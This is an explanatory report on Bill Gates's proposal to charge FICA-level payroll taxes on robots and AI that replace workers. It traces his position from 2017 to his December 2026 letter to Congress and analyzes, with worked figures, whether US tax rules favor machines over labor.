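# Bill Gates's proposal that robots replacing workers should pay FICA taxes

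## What did Bill Gates propose, and what are FICA taxes?

A robot tax is any tax that a government charges because a machine or program does work that people did or could do. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has favored one since 2017. In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, released on 29 September 2026, he tied the idea to an existing American tax, FICA, which he said should be the same whether a person or a robot does the work. He added that society need not automate a job just because a machine would do it for less.

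FICA taxes are the US payroll taxes under the Federal Insurance Contributions Act. They fund Social Security, which pays pensions to retired people and benefits to disabled workers and to the families of workers who have died. They also fund part of Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. Because these taxes depend on wages, they bring in less when companies pay less in wages, and Gates wants to replace that lost revenue.

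### Taxing the work instead of the wage

According to *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, Gates suggested that governments define a "unit of labor" and tax it "independent of whether that's delivered by a human or robot". Either way, he said, "you are paying the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay".

A company that employs a clerk to process invoices currently owes FICA taxes on the clerk's wage. If the company replaces the clerk with an AI system, it no longer pays the wage or the tax, even though the invoices are still being processed. Gates would tax the work itself, so the company would still owe roughly what it owed when it employed the clerk.

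TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes when they replace* reports that Gates supports the tax because the government could keep collecting revenue and people who lose their jobs would have some economic security. The money could come from what companies save by not employing people. According to The News International, Gates regards the tax as one part of the solution to job losses from AI.

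Gates also told Klein that society should get to decide how to protect its workers, even when automation is making them jobless. The "economic signals" may favor an AI system because it costs less, but that "doesn't mean society has to do that". This claim is separate from equal taxation, and a person could accept either and reject the other. Equal taxation removes one advantage of the machine but leaves the choice with the employer, while Gates's remark about cost implies that society might sometimes overrule the employer.

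### How FICA taxes work

FICA taxes are similar to social insurance contributions in Europe. The employer and the employee each pay half. The employee's share is withheld from wages, and the employer pays its share on top of wages. *Automatic Determinations*, the Social Security Administration's page of yearly figures, gives the rates for each side as 6.2% of wages for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare's hospital insurance. Each side therefore pays 7.65%, for a total of 15.3%. Self-employed people pay both shares themselves (12.4% and 2.9%) under a separate law.

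On a wage of $50,000 a year, the sums are as follows.

| | Employee share | Employer share | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security (6.2% each) | $3,100 | $3,100 | $6,200 |
| Medicare (1.45% each) | $725 | $725 | $1,450 |
| All FICA taxes | $3,825 | $3,825 | $7,650 |

So the employer spends $53,825, the worker keeps $46,175 before income tax, and the federal government collects the $7,650 difference. If a machine takes over this job and nothing else changes, the government loses that $7,650 a year, plus any income tax the worker was paying.

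The same figures give a rough idea of how much a FICA-sized charge could alter an employer's decision. Suppose a machine could do this job for $48,000 a year. It is cheaper than the worker today, but a $7,650 tax would raise its cost to $55,650 and make the worker cheaper. A machine that could do the job for $30,000 would still cost far less than the worker, even with the tax. Matching the payroll tax would therefore change the decision only when the costs are close. Stopping employers from choosing the $30,000 machine would require a much higher rate or a different policy.

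In 2026, Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's earnings, so an employee pays at most $11,439, which the employer matches. This ceiling rises to $192,300 in 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The tax writer Kay Bell's *Taxable Social Security wage base in 2027 will be $192,300* (2026) puts the new maximum at $11,923 each for employee and employer. The worker on $50,000 earns less than the ceiling in both years, so the tax applies to the whole wage.

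The ceiling is adjusted using the national average wage from two years earlier. The 2026 figures use the 2024 average of $69,846.57, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026*. At that wage, a worker and employer together owe about $10,700 in FICA taxes.

Medicare tax has had no wage ceiling since 1993. High earners have paid an additional 0.9% since January 2013, according to *Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) In 2026*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare. This surtax applies to wages above $200,000 for a single person and $250,000 for a couple filing jointly. Employers withhold it from wages but do not match it, according to the trade publication Resourceful Finance Pro.

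Together these rules mean that FICA takes a smaller share of very high wages than of ordinary ones. If a single person earns $300,000 in 2026, the employee and employer each pay $11,439 in Social Security tax and $4,350 in ordinary Medicare tax, and the employee pays another $900 in surtax. The total is $32,478, or about 10.8% of the wage, compared with 15.3% for the worker earning $50,000.

In return for their contributions, workers earn credits that help determine whether they qualify for Social Security benefits. In 2026, each $1,890 of earnings brings one credit, up to four a year, so a full-time worker on $50,000 earns all four. The size of a worker's pension depends on earnings over the years, and the Social Security Administration counts those earnings only up to the same yearly ceiling it uses for the tax. Pay above $184,500 in 2026 therefore increases neither the Social Security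 tax nor the pension.

If a machine's owner paid $7,650 a year for it, Social Security and Medicare would receive the money without taking on a new beneficiary, since a machine never retires or goes to hospital. The worker it replaced would stop adding to an earnings record until he or she found other work. A robot version of FICA would therefore collect money as the existing system does, but Gates's reported remarks do not settle whether it would also build up benefits.

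### What Gates left open

Press accounts of the interview give a principle but very few details of how the tax would work, which is normal for a remark in conversation. Some of the missing details change the size of the tax severalfold, and others determine who owes it.

A robot has no income and no legal duty to pay tax, so a person or a company would have to pay the tax that headlines, including TechSpot's, describe in shorthand as paid by robots. The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2017) made this point about an earlier version of the idea, using the example of a harvester driver about to be replaced by a robot. The robot will never negotiate a labor contract or receive any income, so an income tax on it could only be simulated. FICA presents the same difficulty because it is a percentage of a wage.

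In the simple case, the company that used to employ the worker owns the machine and would pay the tax, which is how The News International reads the proposal. But many companies rent their robots, and most buy AI as a service, so the machine's owner and the former employer are often different firms. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, described the tax Gates then had in mind as falling on a robot's "owners or makers". The 2026 reports do not say whether he would now choose the owners or the makers.

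"The same FICA tax" seems to fix the rate at 15.3%, or 7.65% if only the employer's or the worker's share counts, but a robot earns no wage to which that rate could apply. Somebody would have to assign it one, which tax specialists call an imputed wage, or measure its work in some other way. In a 2017 interview, Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and said he would tax the robot "at a similar level" (World Economic Forum, 2017). That works when one robot replaces one known person.

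FICA taxes are harder to apply when one system replaces several people, because the Social Security ceiling applies to each worker separately. Suppose an AI system takes over the jobs of six people earning $50,000 each. Those jobs generated $45,900 a year in FICA taxes. If the law treated the system as one worker earning $300,000, the ceiling would reduce the bill to $31,578, before the surtax on high earners. Gates's phrase about a unit of labor suggests that he would count six jobs, since he wants to tax the amount of work rather than the worker, but he has not said so in the reported remarks.

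Taken literally, the FICA tax that Gates said a human worker "would pay" is $3,825 on a $50,000 wage, and the employer would pay another $3,825. With a robot, there is no employee to withhold tax from. If the robot's owner owed only the employer share, the government would lose $3,825 for each such job, while charging the owner both shares would keep FICA revenue unchanged. Self-employed people already pay both shares, so the larger charge has a precedent in US tax law. It also better fits Gates's aim of preserving revenue. But it is an inference that the proposal covers both shares, and that reading doubles the tax to $7,650.

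Gates spoke of a robot when discussing FICA and of an AI when discussing costs, but he very probably means both. In an essay published in August 2026, he called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small pieces of text or other data in which use of an AI model is measured and usually billed. It is still unclear whether many other machines would count. A self-checkout till does part of a cashier's job, for example, and accounting software does work that once required many clerks. It is also unclear from the reports whether the tax would apply to machines already in use, or to work that a company has never employed a person to do.

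According to Fortune (2026), Gates wrote in the August essay that a tax should be targeted so that it does not slow the "purely beneficial uses of AI", such as cheaper medicine and education. FICA applies regardless of how beneficial the work is. A hospital owes it on a nurse's wage just as a bank owes it on a teller's. If equal work should carry equal tax, an AI system that does a nurse's work should be taxed too, and exempting it because it is beneficial would break that rule. Gates may have a way to reconcile the two, but the reported parts of the interview do not contain one.

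FICA revenue funds Social Security and Medicare, not retraining. In August, Gates wanted a tax on automation to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. If the charge on machines only replaces the $7,650 that a displaced worker and the former employer no longer pay, and all of it goes to Social Security and Medicare, nothing is left for retraining or extra support. Congress could direct part of the money elsewhere, which would leave those two programs with less than they had before the machine replaced the worker, or it could set the charge higher than FICA. It could also credit some of the payment to the displaced worker's own earnings record.

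## How has Gates's position developed since 2017?

Gates first argued for a robot tax in 2017, saying that a machine that takes over a person's job should bring in about as much tax as the person did. He repeated that comparison in his interview with Klein in September 2026. In between, he extended the proposed tax to software and accepted that it would reduce economic efficiency somewhat. His latest appeal, a letter to Congress in December 2026, is vaguer about tax than the interview was. His forecast has changed more than his tax proposal has. He now expects machines to take over far more kinds of work, and sooner.

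### The 2017 interview

In February 2017 Kevin J. Delaney, editor in chief of the business news site Quartz, asked Gates about taxing the installation of factory robots to pay for retraining. Gates's answer, which The Washington Times (2017) dates to 17 February, used his example of the $50,000 factory worker, whose pay brings in "income tax, social security tax, all those things". He was therefore thinking of more than payroll tax, and of a charge higher than the $7,650 that FICA alone would raise.

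He wanted to use the money to move people into work that machines did badly. He said that looking after the elderly, teaching smaller classes and helping children with special needs all depended on human empathy and were all short of people. If automation freed a warehouse worker and the tax paid to retrain that person as a carer, society would come out "net ahead". He did not think businesses could organize this, because much of the freed labor would have to go to helping people on lower incomes. He also liked that a tax raises the money first and leaves open how to spend it.

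When Delaney asked whether such a tax could avoid discouraging innovation, Gates said governments should be willing to slow adoption "somewhat" and use the time to learn which communities automation was hurting and which transition programs worked. He called taxation "certainly a better way to handle it than just banning some elements".

The idea was poorly received. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, Pringle (2026) recalls that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, thought Gates "seriously astray" and likened the tax to protectionism. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, objected that some robots make workers more useful, so a tax that discouraged firms from buying them could reduce hiring. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body with a stake in the debate, said that robots create jobs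 by raising productivity and that Gates was trying to solve a problem that did not exist.

### Why he now expects faster job losses

In January 2026, Gates subtitled his annual letter, *The Year Ahead* (2026), "Optimism with Footnotes". By August he was warning of an upheaval that nobody had a plan for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that recent progress in AI had far surpassed his expectations. He singled out Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. He was shocked to find it "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at programming, the subject he knows best.

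In 2017, Gates mostly gave examples of physical work: warehouse work, driving and cleaning rooms. He expected robots to be doing all three within about 20 years. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay published on his website that August, he argues that office jobs in sales, customer service, software engineering and paralegal work could be among the first to go, with entry-level and mid-level workers most exposed. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed much of the essay as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026).

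The essay argues for speed mainly by contrasting AI with Americans' move from farms to offices, which took generations and created jobs that called for human thinking. AI may replace that thinking as well. In a line quoted by Good Morning America, Gates writes that AI "for the first time can replace and exceed human cognition". He also told The New York Times, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that AI will spread through the whole economy, so workers laid off in one industry will find few openings in others. New jobs will appear, but Gates expects most of them to require skills that take many years to learn.

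Competition would then determine how quickly companies automate. Once one company automates and uses the savings to cut prices, its rivals come under heavy pressure to follow, and start-ups will automate even if established firms don't. Gates expects the largest change when AI can do a job with almost no errors. Until then, companies have to pay someone to check the output, which limits their savings.

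Gates expects automation of physical work to follow a little later. He thinks many Americans underestimate robots that can handle objects precisely, partly because much of the best work is happening in China and partly because they have seen viral videos of robots dancing clumsily. He expects the machines to become much cheaper and, by the end of the decade, to start competing with people for some jobs in construction and hospitality. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) describes this as a likely shift to robots in those industries by 2030 or so. That is a stronger claim than the one in Gates's essay, because robots can start competing for hotel work several years before most hotels buy one.

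Gates points to a fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no such fall among their older colleagues. That fits his account, but it concerns only one age group, and he accepts that the effect on office work is still limited. The rest of his account is a forecast. Its strongest part seems to be his argument about breadth, because AI, unlike earlier machines, affects most mental work. His date for robots has weaker support. The essay gives a reason to expect prices to fall, but doesn't explain why the competition should start by 2030 rather than 2035. Another reason for some caution about the forecast is that in 2017 he did not single out the office jobs that he now thinks will go first.

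Gates already accepted in 2017 that automation would make people richer and that their extra spending would create jobs for some of the displaced workers. He now doubts that AI will create more jobs than it removes, as earlier technologies did, and called that idea "a hell of a claim" in his New York Times interview. Much of the case for acting early depends on this doubt being justified. If he is wrong, a tax that slows automation would delay its benefits to protect workers who would have found other jobs anyway.

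### Tokens, robots and a concession to economists

The August essay proposes taxing both AI tokens and robots. A tax on robots alone would miss most of the jobs that Gates now expects to go first, because a company can replace a customer service team with a language model without buying a robot.

A token tax would also change what the government measures. In 2017 Gates wanted the tax on a robot to match the tax that the job it replaced used to bring in. A token tax depends on how much AI a company uses, whether or not anyone loses a job. A law firm whose paralegals use AI to check their own work would pay it, while a firm that replaced ten clerks with a very efficient model might pay little.

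*Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*, from the accounting news site Going Concern, reprints the passage on tax, which gives two reasons for the change. The first is lost revenue, because people who work less pay less income tax just when more of them need retraining and support. Gates made much the same argument in 2017. The second, which he did not give in the Quartz interview, is that an employer owes payroll taxes on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct the price of a robot immediately, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". If the tax code does favor machines, the second reason makes the proposed tax easier to defend, because it would partly offset that advantage.

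Gates writes that the tax would slow the move away from human labor only "a little", and an example elsewhere in the essay may explain why. He imagines a worker on $20 an hour losing a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. With the employer share of FICA, the worker costs the company $21.53 an hour. Charging both shares of FICA on the robot, as though it earned the worker's wage, would add $3.06 and bring its cost to $13.06. The company would still save $8.47 an hour by automating. To remove the saving altogether, the tax would have to be $11.53 an hour, or about 58% of the wage. With a gap this wide, a FICA-sized tax would raise money but do very little to keep the worker in the job.

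The essay is more specific than the 2017 interview about who should benefit. Gates lists workers who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or pay fall, and the places where the losses are concentrated. Care and teaching still matter to him. In 2017 he treated them as work that people were especially well suited to and that displaced workers could move into, but he now expects machines to become able to do much of it and would reserve some jobs for humans by rule. He therefore no longer prefers taxing automation to banning parts of it, and wants some of each.

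Gates concedes to his critics that the tax is "not optimally efficient in an economic sense" but says they overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He argues that because innovation is accelerating, society can accept "a little inefficiency" if it keeps people in work. This is a reasonable reply to Summers, who complained that the tax would hold back progress. But it does not answer Seamans, because if taxing robots reduces hiring in firms where robots and people work together, society bears the inefficiency and still loses some of the jobs.

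Gates calls the tax "part of a wise response." According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, he also writes in the essay that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide. He does not expect one because he thinks the geopolitical and economic pressures are too strong. A tax needs less agreement, since one country can adopt it alone.

### From FICA to the letter to Congress

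The August passage gave no rate, but a month later Gates supplied one by naming FICA in the Klein interview. This was closer to his 2017 position than to the essay, because the charge would again depend on the work done rather than the number of tokens used. It was also narrower than the 2017 version, which had included income tax. Press accounts of the interview do not make clear whether he meant the FICA charge to replace the token tax, add to it, or illustrate the principle. The difference matters because a company that uses a great deal of AI but has dismissed nobody would owe a token tax, but might owe nothing under a rule that applied only to replaced workers.

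In November 2026 he spoke about taxing the very rich. On 4 December he published an open letter to the members and members-elect of the next Congress, with seven steps for their first 100 days. Fried (2026) writes in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* that the letter builds on the August essay and gives more detail on what the US government should do. This is true of AI safety, where he wants companies to share their evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, but he seems to have become less specific on tax.

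The fourth step deals with jobs. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, summarizes it as better tracking of the job market, retraining that starts now, and tax rules that favor employment. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that Gates urged lawmakers to consider changing tax laws to encourage employment over automation. Fried omits "consider" and reports that Gates asked for the change. None of the three mentions a robot tax, a token tax or FICA.

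Congress could meet a request in those terms by taxing machines, making companies deduct the cost of equipment over several years, or cutting the payroll tax on human wages. The payroll tax cut would encourage hiring but shrink the revenue that Gates wanted to protect when he spoke to Klein. He may have kept the wording loose on purpose, since he subtitled *My open letter to Congress about AI* "A bipartisan AI agenda for the first 100 days", and a new tax is hard to sell to both parties. In August he described himself as "still a big proponent" of the robot tax, and no one has reported that he withdrew that support in the letter, so it should not be read as a retreat.

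Marsano reports that the effect on jobs is still relatively small, but Gates urged lawmakers in the letter to prepare now, because "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late". He compared the scale of what is needed to the public employment programs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars in federal spending during the Covid pandemic. He asked for federal money for retraining. The August essay connected retraining money to a tax on automation, but the accounts of the letter do not.

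### What Gates has disclosed about his own interests

Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which sells AI services and is racing to help corporate customers adopt them. In the August essay, he writes that he is giving back the wealth he accumulated there and has worked on this full time since 2008. According to his website, the deadline for giving away virtually all of it is 20 years. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he would support a tax that took 62% of his wealth, or $101 billion, which implies a fortune of about $163 billion then.

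Gates told The New York Times that his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. He also argued that he knows the industry from the inside and no longer has the profit motive of someone running a company. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that he left Microsoft's board in 2020. He avoided criticizing Microsoft or any other company by name.

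In these disclosures, Gates describes where his money came from and what he plans to do with it, but not how much he still holds in Microsoft or other companies that build AI or robots. A token tax would probably reduce the value of any such holdings by making the companies' services more expensive, so he has no obvious financial motive for proposing one. He does have a stake in which uses Congress would exempt as beneficial, though through his charity rather than his personal income. The Gates Foundation promotes AI in health, education and farming, mostly in poor countries, and its projects would cost less if the exemption covered those uses.

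## Does the US tax system favor machines over workers?

The US tax system favors machines, but only partly for the reason Gates gives. In his August essay, he contrasted the payroll tax on workers with the immediate write-off for robots. The AI researcher Etzioni draws the same contrast in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* and says he would "sign the robot tax tomorrow". Payroll tax makes workers more expensive relative to machines, but the immediate write-off alone does not, because employers deduct wages just as quickly. Gates's contrast also omits the advantage machines have when a company borrows to buy them and deducts the interest.

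### How companies write off machines

A company pays tax on its profit, so each cost it can deduct lowers its tax bill. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $100,000 deduction saves $21,000. For a machine, the timing of the deduction matters most. The ordinary rules spread it over several years because a machine wears out gradually. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) gives the schedule for a machine with a ten-year tax life. Its owner deducts 10% of the price in the first year, 18% in the second, 14.4% in the third and smaller amounts after that.

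Since 2002, Congress has repeatedly let companies deduct more of a machine's price in the first year. The extra first-year deduction began at 30%, later rose to 50%, and reached 100% in 2018. It then fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and was due to reach zero in 2027. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored the 100% deduction for eligible property acquired after 19 January 2025, according to the IRS (2026), the federal tax agency.

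The rule covers most equipment and software. The law also restored the immediate write-off for research, including software that a company writes for itself. Since 2022, companies had been deducting those costs over five years. The law temporarily covers new factory buildings too. Brosy (2025), in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, reports an official estimate that the equipment write-off will cost $363 billion in its first ten years. He puts the cost over the following 15 years at $302 billion. The yearly cost falls because the government recovers much of the early loss later, when companies have no deductions left to take on the equipment they have already written off.

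Many companies that automate office work don't use these rules directly, because they rent AI by the month or by the token. They deduct the fee as an ordinary business expense, much as they deduct a salary. The AI provider gets the write-off for buying the servers and may pass on some of the benefit in lower prices.

### Why the write-off alone gives machines no edge

Watson points out in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that companies already deduct labor costs in full when they incur them. An immediate write-off therefore gives machines the same tax treatment that wages have always had. Watson works for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors light taxes on investment, but his arithmetic is correct here.

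Suppose a company can spend $53,825 this year on either a worker, including the employer share of FICA, or a machine that does the same job and lasts exactly a year. Either way, it deducts the full amount, which saves $11,303 in corporate tax and leaves a net cost of $42,522, so the deduction gives it no reason to prefer the machine.

Slow deductions would put a longer-lasting machine at a disadvantage. If a company buys a robot for $200,000 and deducts $40,000 in each of five years, starting immediately, it saves $42,000 in tax. But if it could earn 5% on its money elsewhere, those savings are worth only about $38,200 on the day it buys the robot. An immediate write-off gives it the full $42,000 at once, which removes a penalty of about $3,800. That penalty is small compared with the $7,650 a year in FICA on a $50,000 job.

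The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) finds that the effective tax rate at company level is zero when a company buys a machine with its shareholders' money and deducts the price immediately. On a $100,000 machine, the deduction saves the company $21,000, so the machine costs it $79,000. The company later pays 21% of the machine's earnings in tax and keeps 79%, so its percentage return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. Companies also deduct spending on staff training immediately, and the service calculates the same effective rate for training as for software.

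The article *The Oligarchy Virus* argues that the tax rules favor robots, but one of its examples seems to contradict this. It compares a worker who costs $100,000 a year with a $415,000 robot that, including loan interest, costs the same amount each year for five years. Over those five years, the employer saves $105,000 in tax either way. With the worker, the saving is $21,000 a year. With the robot, the employer saves $87,150 immediately by writing off the price and $17,850 over the life of the loan by deducting $85,000 of interest.

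The robot's tax advantage in this example comes from deducting the loan interest, which saves the employer an extra $17,850. The write-off gives no advantage by itself, even though its saving comes early. At the loan's interest rate of about 6.5%, the five yearly savings of $21,000 that the employer gets for the worker are also worth $87,150 on the day of purchase.

### How borrowing gives machines an advantage

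Deducting interest favors machines because a lot of the interest goes to retirement accounts and other lenders that owe no tax on it. If lenders paid tax on all the interest they received, their tax would offset the borrower's saving. Keightley and Gravelle (2025), in *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment*, add that companies deduct nominal interest, which includes compensation for inflation. If a company pays 6.5% interest while prices rise by 2.5%, its loan costs about 4% a year after inflation, but it deducts the full 6.5%.

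A company can deduct the interest whether it borrows to buy machines or to pay wages. But borrowing matters much more for machines, because a robot may take years to pay for itself, while a company usually recovers wages from its customers within weeks or months.

Congress limits interest deductions to 30% of a company's earnings. The 2025 law loosened the limit by measuring earnings before subtracting depreciation, which raises the cap. The Congressional Research Service assumes that corporations can now deduct about 98% of their interest, so the limit does little to reduce the subsidy overall.

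The service's estimates for corporations show how much financing affects the tax on an investment. The service defines the effective tax rate as the share of the return on a new, barely worthwhile investment that goes to taxes on the company, its shareholders and its lenders over the investment's life. A negative rate means the tax system subsidizes the investment.

| Corporate investment | 2025, under the old law | 2025, under the new law |
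|---|---|---|
| Equipment, shareholders' money | 16.1% | 9.3% |
| Equipment, typical mix (about one-third debt) | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Equipment, all debt | −10.7% | −21.2% |
| Ready-made software, shareholders' money | 24.5% | 7.8% |
| Ready-made software, typical mix | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Ready-made software, all debt | 3.4% | −23.3% |

Brosy, who uses a separate model at the Tax Policy Center, finds that the law cut the rate on corporate equipment by 8.4 percentage points, close to the Congressional Research Service's figure of 7.5. Their estimates of debt's advantage over shareholders' money differ more. Brosy finds only a small advantage when he averages across all kinds of investment, while the service finds a gap of about 30 points for equipment. The tax system very probably subsidizes machines that companies buy with debt, but the size of that subsidy is uncertain.

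Many smaller businesses pay no corporate tax because their owners report the profits on personal tax returns. For unincorporated businesses, the service puts the new rate at −2.9% on equipment and −5.5% on software, far below the 11.7% it finds across all their investments except land and inventories. In testimony to a House committee, Watson (2026) cited a similar overall estimate of 12.6%, by Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute. These averages are a poor guide to how the tax system treats a robot because commercial buildings and rental housing raise them.

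Even a large change in these rates has a small effect on what a machine costs to use. Equipment and software lose value quickly, so most of their yearly cost is depreciation, and the tax falls on the smaller part, the return to investors. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law lowered the yearly cost of corporate equipment by 2.5% and of ready-made software by 1.7%. On a yearly cost of $50,000, that saves $1,250 for equipment or $850 for software. Payroll tax on a $50,000 job is at least six times either amount.

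### Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's estimate of excess automation

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether the US tax system leads companies to automate more than is good for society. They first estimated that labor is taxed at an effective rate of 25.5%. They included the full 15.3% payroll tax, because most people whose jobs are at risk earn less than the Social Security ceiling, and an average income tax of about 10%. They also counted a dollar of employer benefits, such as health insurance, as worth only about 65 cents to workers. Including the welfare and disability payments that people lose when they find work raised the rate to 33.5%.

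For machines, they calculated separate rates by type of asset, type of business and source of finance, then averaged them, weighted by how much companies invest in each. The effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. Faster write-offs explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. Over the same period, the rate on labor barely changed.

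They then put these rates into a model that treats the economy as a list of tasks, ordered from those that machines do far better than people to those where people have the greatest advantage. Companies automate up to the task where a machine and a worker cost the same after tax. A heavier tax on labor moves that point further along the list, so machines take over tasks where they are barely better than people, or where only the tax makes them cheaper.

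The authors call this "so-so automation". Companies save very little by automating such tasks, but workers still lose their jobs. Those losses matter more in the model because it assumes that employment is already too low. The authors represent this with a 15% gap between what a job pays and what the worker gives up by taking it, based on studies of how much workers' long-run earnings fall after they lose a job. Preventing a so-so automation project therefore costs the economy almost nothing and keeps someone in a job that pays more than they give up by taking it.

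In the model, the best tax rates would be 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital, compared with actual rates of 25.5% and 10% in the 2010s. Moving to those rates would shrink the range of automated tasks, the paper's main measure of excess automation, by 4.1%. It would also raise employment by 4.0% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. Overall welfare would rise by the equivalent of a 0.38% increase in consumption.

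They therefore favor taxing labor less and capital more, and suggest raising capital taxes through a higher corporate income tax and smaller depreciation deductions. They calculate that the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government about $163,000 per additional job, while spending the same money on lower labor taxes, such as a payroll tax cut, would have cost about $46,000 per job. Raising capital taxes at the same time would have paid for an even larger cut, almost eliminating the payroll tax, at about $32,000 per job.

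The authors support a tax on automation only if Congress can't make those changes. If other taxes stayed at their 2010s levels, the best automation tax in the model would be 10.15%. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14% and output would fall by 0.1%. If Congress also used the revenue to lower labor taxes slightly, the best rate would be about 13% and employment would rise by 1.96%.

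This only partly supports Gates's proposal. He would apply FICA to a robot that replaces a worker, no matter how much better the robot is at the job. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax automation only in tasks where people still have a significant advantage, and in some cases would subsidize machines for the tasks machines do best. They also find no need for an automation tax once taxes on labor and capital are set optimally.

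Their main results use the 10% rate from before 2017. The Congressional Research Service's lower estimates for 2025 suggest that the gap between tax rates on labor and machines has since widened, but the two sources use different methods, so their figures don't form a single series.

### Objections to the estimate

The result depends heavily on how much investment would shrink if Congress taxed it more. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 0.65% when investors keep 1% more of their return. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cites an earlier study that put the response at 6% to 14%. Robert Hall suggested that if the supply of capital were infinitely responsive, the best tax on it would be around 10%, the rate Acemoglu and colleagues say the US charged in the 2010s. Lawrence Katz worried that capital can easily move abroad.

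Acemoglu replied that a single company may be able to raise capital easily even though total saving responds much less. He thought the best studies put that response at about 0.7, but agreed that the evidence is noisy. The authors still find a bias against labor when they raise their figure to 1. The gains they find are about half as large if companies have as much trouble raising capital as the model assumes workers have in finding jobs. So the finding that the US taxes labor more heavily than equipment is fairly secure, but the finding that it should do the reverse is much less so.

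Zwick also thought the authors might be understating the tax on capital. A write-off lowers a company's tax payments now and raises them later, so measuring them just after Congress introduces one makes the system look more generous than it is. The Tax Foundation gives the same warning about the 2025 law. The Congressional Research Service's estimates largely avoid this problem because they count tax over the whole life of an investment. A faster write-off is worth more when interest rates are higher, and Zwick added that it was worth little when he wrote in 2020 because rates were low.

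Watson questions whether the US taxes capital more lightly than labor. He cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on labor were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. But those are average rates, which include tax on the profits from past investments, while a company deciding whether to buy another robot cares about the tax on that robot. Watson draws this distinction himself and defends a zero rate on investments that just break even, so he mainly disagrees with Acemoglu and colleagues about whether a low rate is desirable.

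The legal scholar Hemel (2020), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, argues that the word "favor" assumes a view of what the government ought to tax. Current law taxes capital too lightly if the government ought to tax all income, including income from investments, but too heavily if it ought to tax only consumption, because any tax on investment returns would then be too high. Hemel also points out that robots take a lot of human labor to design and build. The engineers and others who do that work often pay higher tax rates than the workers their machines replace.

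The economist Erik Brynjolfsson takes the opposite side in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He notes that Congress equalized the top tax rates on labor and capital income in 1986, but by 2021 they were 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. The gap is good evidence that the system favors wealthy investors over highly paid employees. It is less relevant to an employer choosing between a robot and a $50,000 clerk, who pays far less than 37%.

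### When equal FICA would change an employer's decision

A worker with a $50,000 salary costs the employer $53,825 a year and takes home $46,175 before income tax, because each pays half of the $7,650 in FICA taxes. If machines are untaxed, the employer will replace the worker with any machine that does the same job for less than $53,825 a year. If the employer must pay the same $7,650 on the machine, it will buy only a machine that costs less than $46,175 before the tax. The tax therefore changes the decision only when the machine costs between $46,175 and $53,825.

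| Yearly charge on the machine | The employer buys it if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | $53,825 |
| Employer share only ($3,825) | $50,000 |
| Both shares ($7,650) | $46,175 |
| Both shares plus $5,000 for lost income tax | $41,175 |

The last row uses the 10% average rate from Acemoglu and colleagues and is closer to Gates's 2017 proposal, which included income tax. All the rows assume that the company can deduct the charge from its taxable profit, as it deducts its share of FICA now. If it couldn't, charging both shares would lower the limit to about $44,100.

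These amounts are yearly costs, not purchase prices. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, corporate equipment costs about 18 cents a year for each dollar of its price. Ignoring power and repairs, the tax would change an employer's decision only if the robot's price were between roughly $251,000 and $292,000. Employers would buy a cheaper robot with or without the tax, and would keep the worker if the robot cost more than that.

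Within that range, Gates is right that payroll tax encourages companies to replace workers with machines. Suppose the machine costs $50,000 a year. The company saves $3,825 by buying it, but only because it avoids $7,650 in payroll tax. The worker was willing to do the job for $46,175 before income tax, so $50,000 worth of machinery replaces work that somebody would have done for less. An equal charge on the machine would prevent that.

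If a company had to pay both the employer's and the worker's shares of FICA on the machine, it would automate this job only when doing so cut the job's cost by more than 14.2%. That is slightly above the 10% to 13% thresholds that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, so the charge would be reasonable in size by their standard, though it would apply to many more machines than their proposal would.

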